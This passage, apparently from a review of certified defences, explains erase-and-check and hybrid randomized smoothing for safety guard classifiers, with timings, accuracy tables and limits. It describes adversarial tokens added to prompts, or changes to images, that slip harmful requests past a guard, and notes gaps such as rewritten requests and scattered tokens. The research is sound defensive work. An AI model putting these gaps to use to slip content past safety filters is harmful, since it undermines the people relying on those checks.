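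Computing time depends on where the attacker can add text. Covering up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, the software must try deleting blocks of every possible length from every starting point. If the added tokens can be scattered, it must try deleting every combination of tokens, which gives 60,460 versions for up to six deletions from a 20-token prompt. In tests with DistilBERT, covering two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, four took 4.59 seconds and six took 28.11 seconds.

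Checking fewer of the shortened prompts is faster but removes the guarantee. A variant that checked a random 30% of them still caught over 90% of attacks, in under 0.03 seconds each. However, the attack targeted only the DistilBERT guard, and an attacker who targeted the whole procedure might do better.

The guard's recall on plain requests also limits the certificate. The 100% figure comes from 120 blunt requests, and DistilBERT was trained on others from the same collection. The certificate doesn't cover a fully rewritten request, because deleting words from it doesn't recover the original.

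### Smoothing text and images together

Some guards must classify an image and its caption together, because the pair can be hateful even when each is harmless alone. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a certificate for attacks that change both. The method creates random copies of the input by replacing some text tokens and adding Gaussian noise to the image. It then calculates how far the share of copies labelled "unsafe" could fall under the worst joint attack.

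Separate certificates for the text and the image can't simply be combined. An attack may stay within both limits and still change the verdict, because its two halves work together. Delattre and colleagues therefore rank the random copies by a joint likelihood ratio,

$$\gamma(z_1, z_2) = \frac{p_1(z_1 \mid x_1')}{p_1(z_1 \mid x_1)} \cdot \frac{p_2(z_2 \mid x_2')}{p_2(z_2 \mid x_2)}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the original text and image, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are the attacked ones, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random copies. The ratio measures how much more likely a copy is after the attack than before it, and the worst case then follows from the same knapsack argument as for text alone.

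The random replacements can destroy the meaning the guard needs. The next table gives the guard's accuracy on smoothed text, with no noise added to the image.

| Share of eligible tokens replaced | Tokens anywhere in the text | Only tokens in the added text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.71% | 100.00% |
| 25% | 32.38% | 94.85% |
| 50% | 3.81% | 88.84% |

Changing only the added text leaves the original request readable. But this appears to require knowing where the original text ends, which an attacked prompt doesn't mark. Erase-and-check avoids the problem by trying every possible length of the added text.

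At a replacement rate of 25%, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, and almost no inputs had a certificate for five or more. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere, the average fell to 0.33. Both averages come from about 100 examples for which at least one method had produced a useful certificate, so they would be lower across all inputs.

The certificates also rely on a very low threshold. The smoothed guard flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its random copies looks unsafe. This makes it hard for an attacker to avoid being flagged, but a harmless input could also be flagged by chance. The main tests used only inputs that the guard had already labelled unsafe, so they don't measure these false alarms.

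Certifying each input took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, because the guard had to classify 10,000 random copies of it and the method evaluated several limits on the number of changed tokens. At that rate, one processor could certify about 170 inputs a day. A simplified version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes to both the text and the image.
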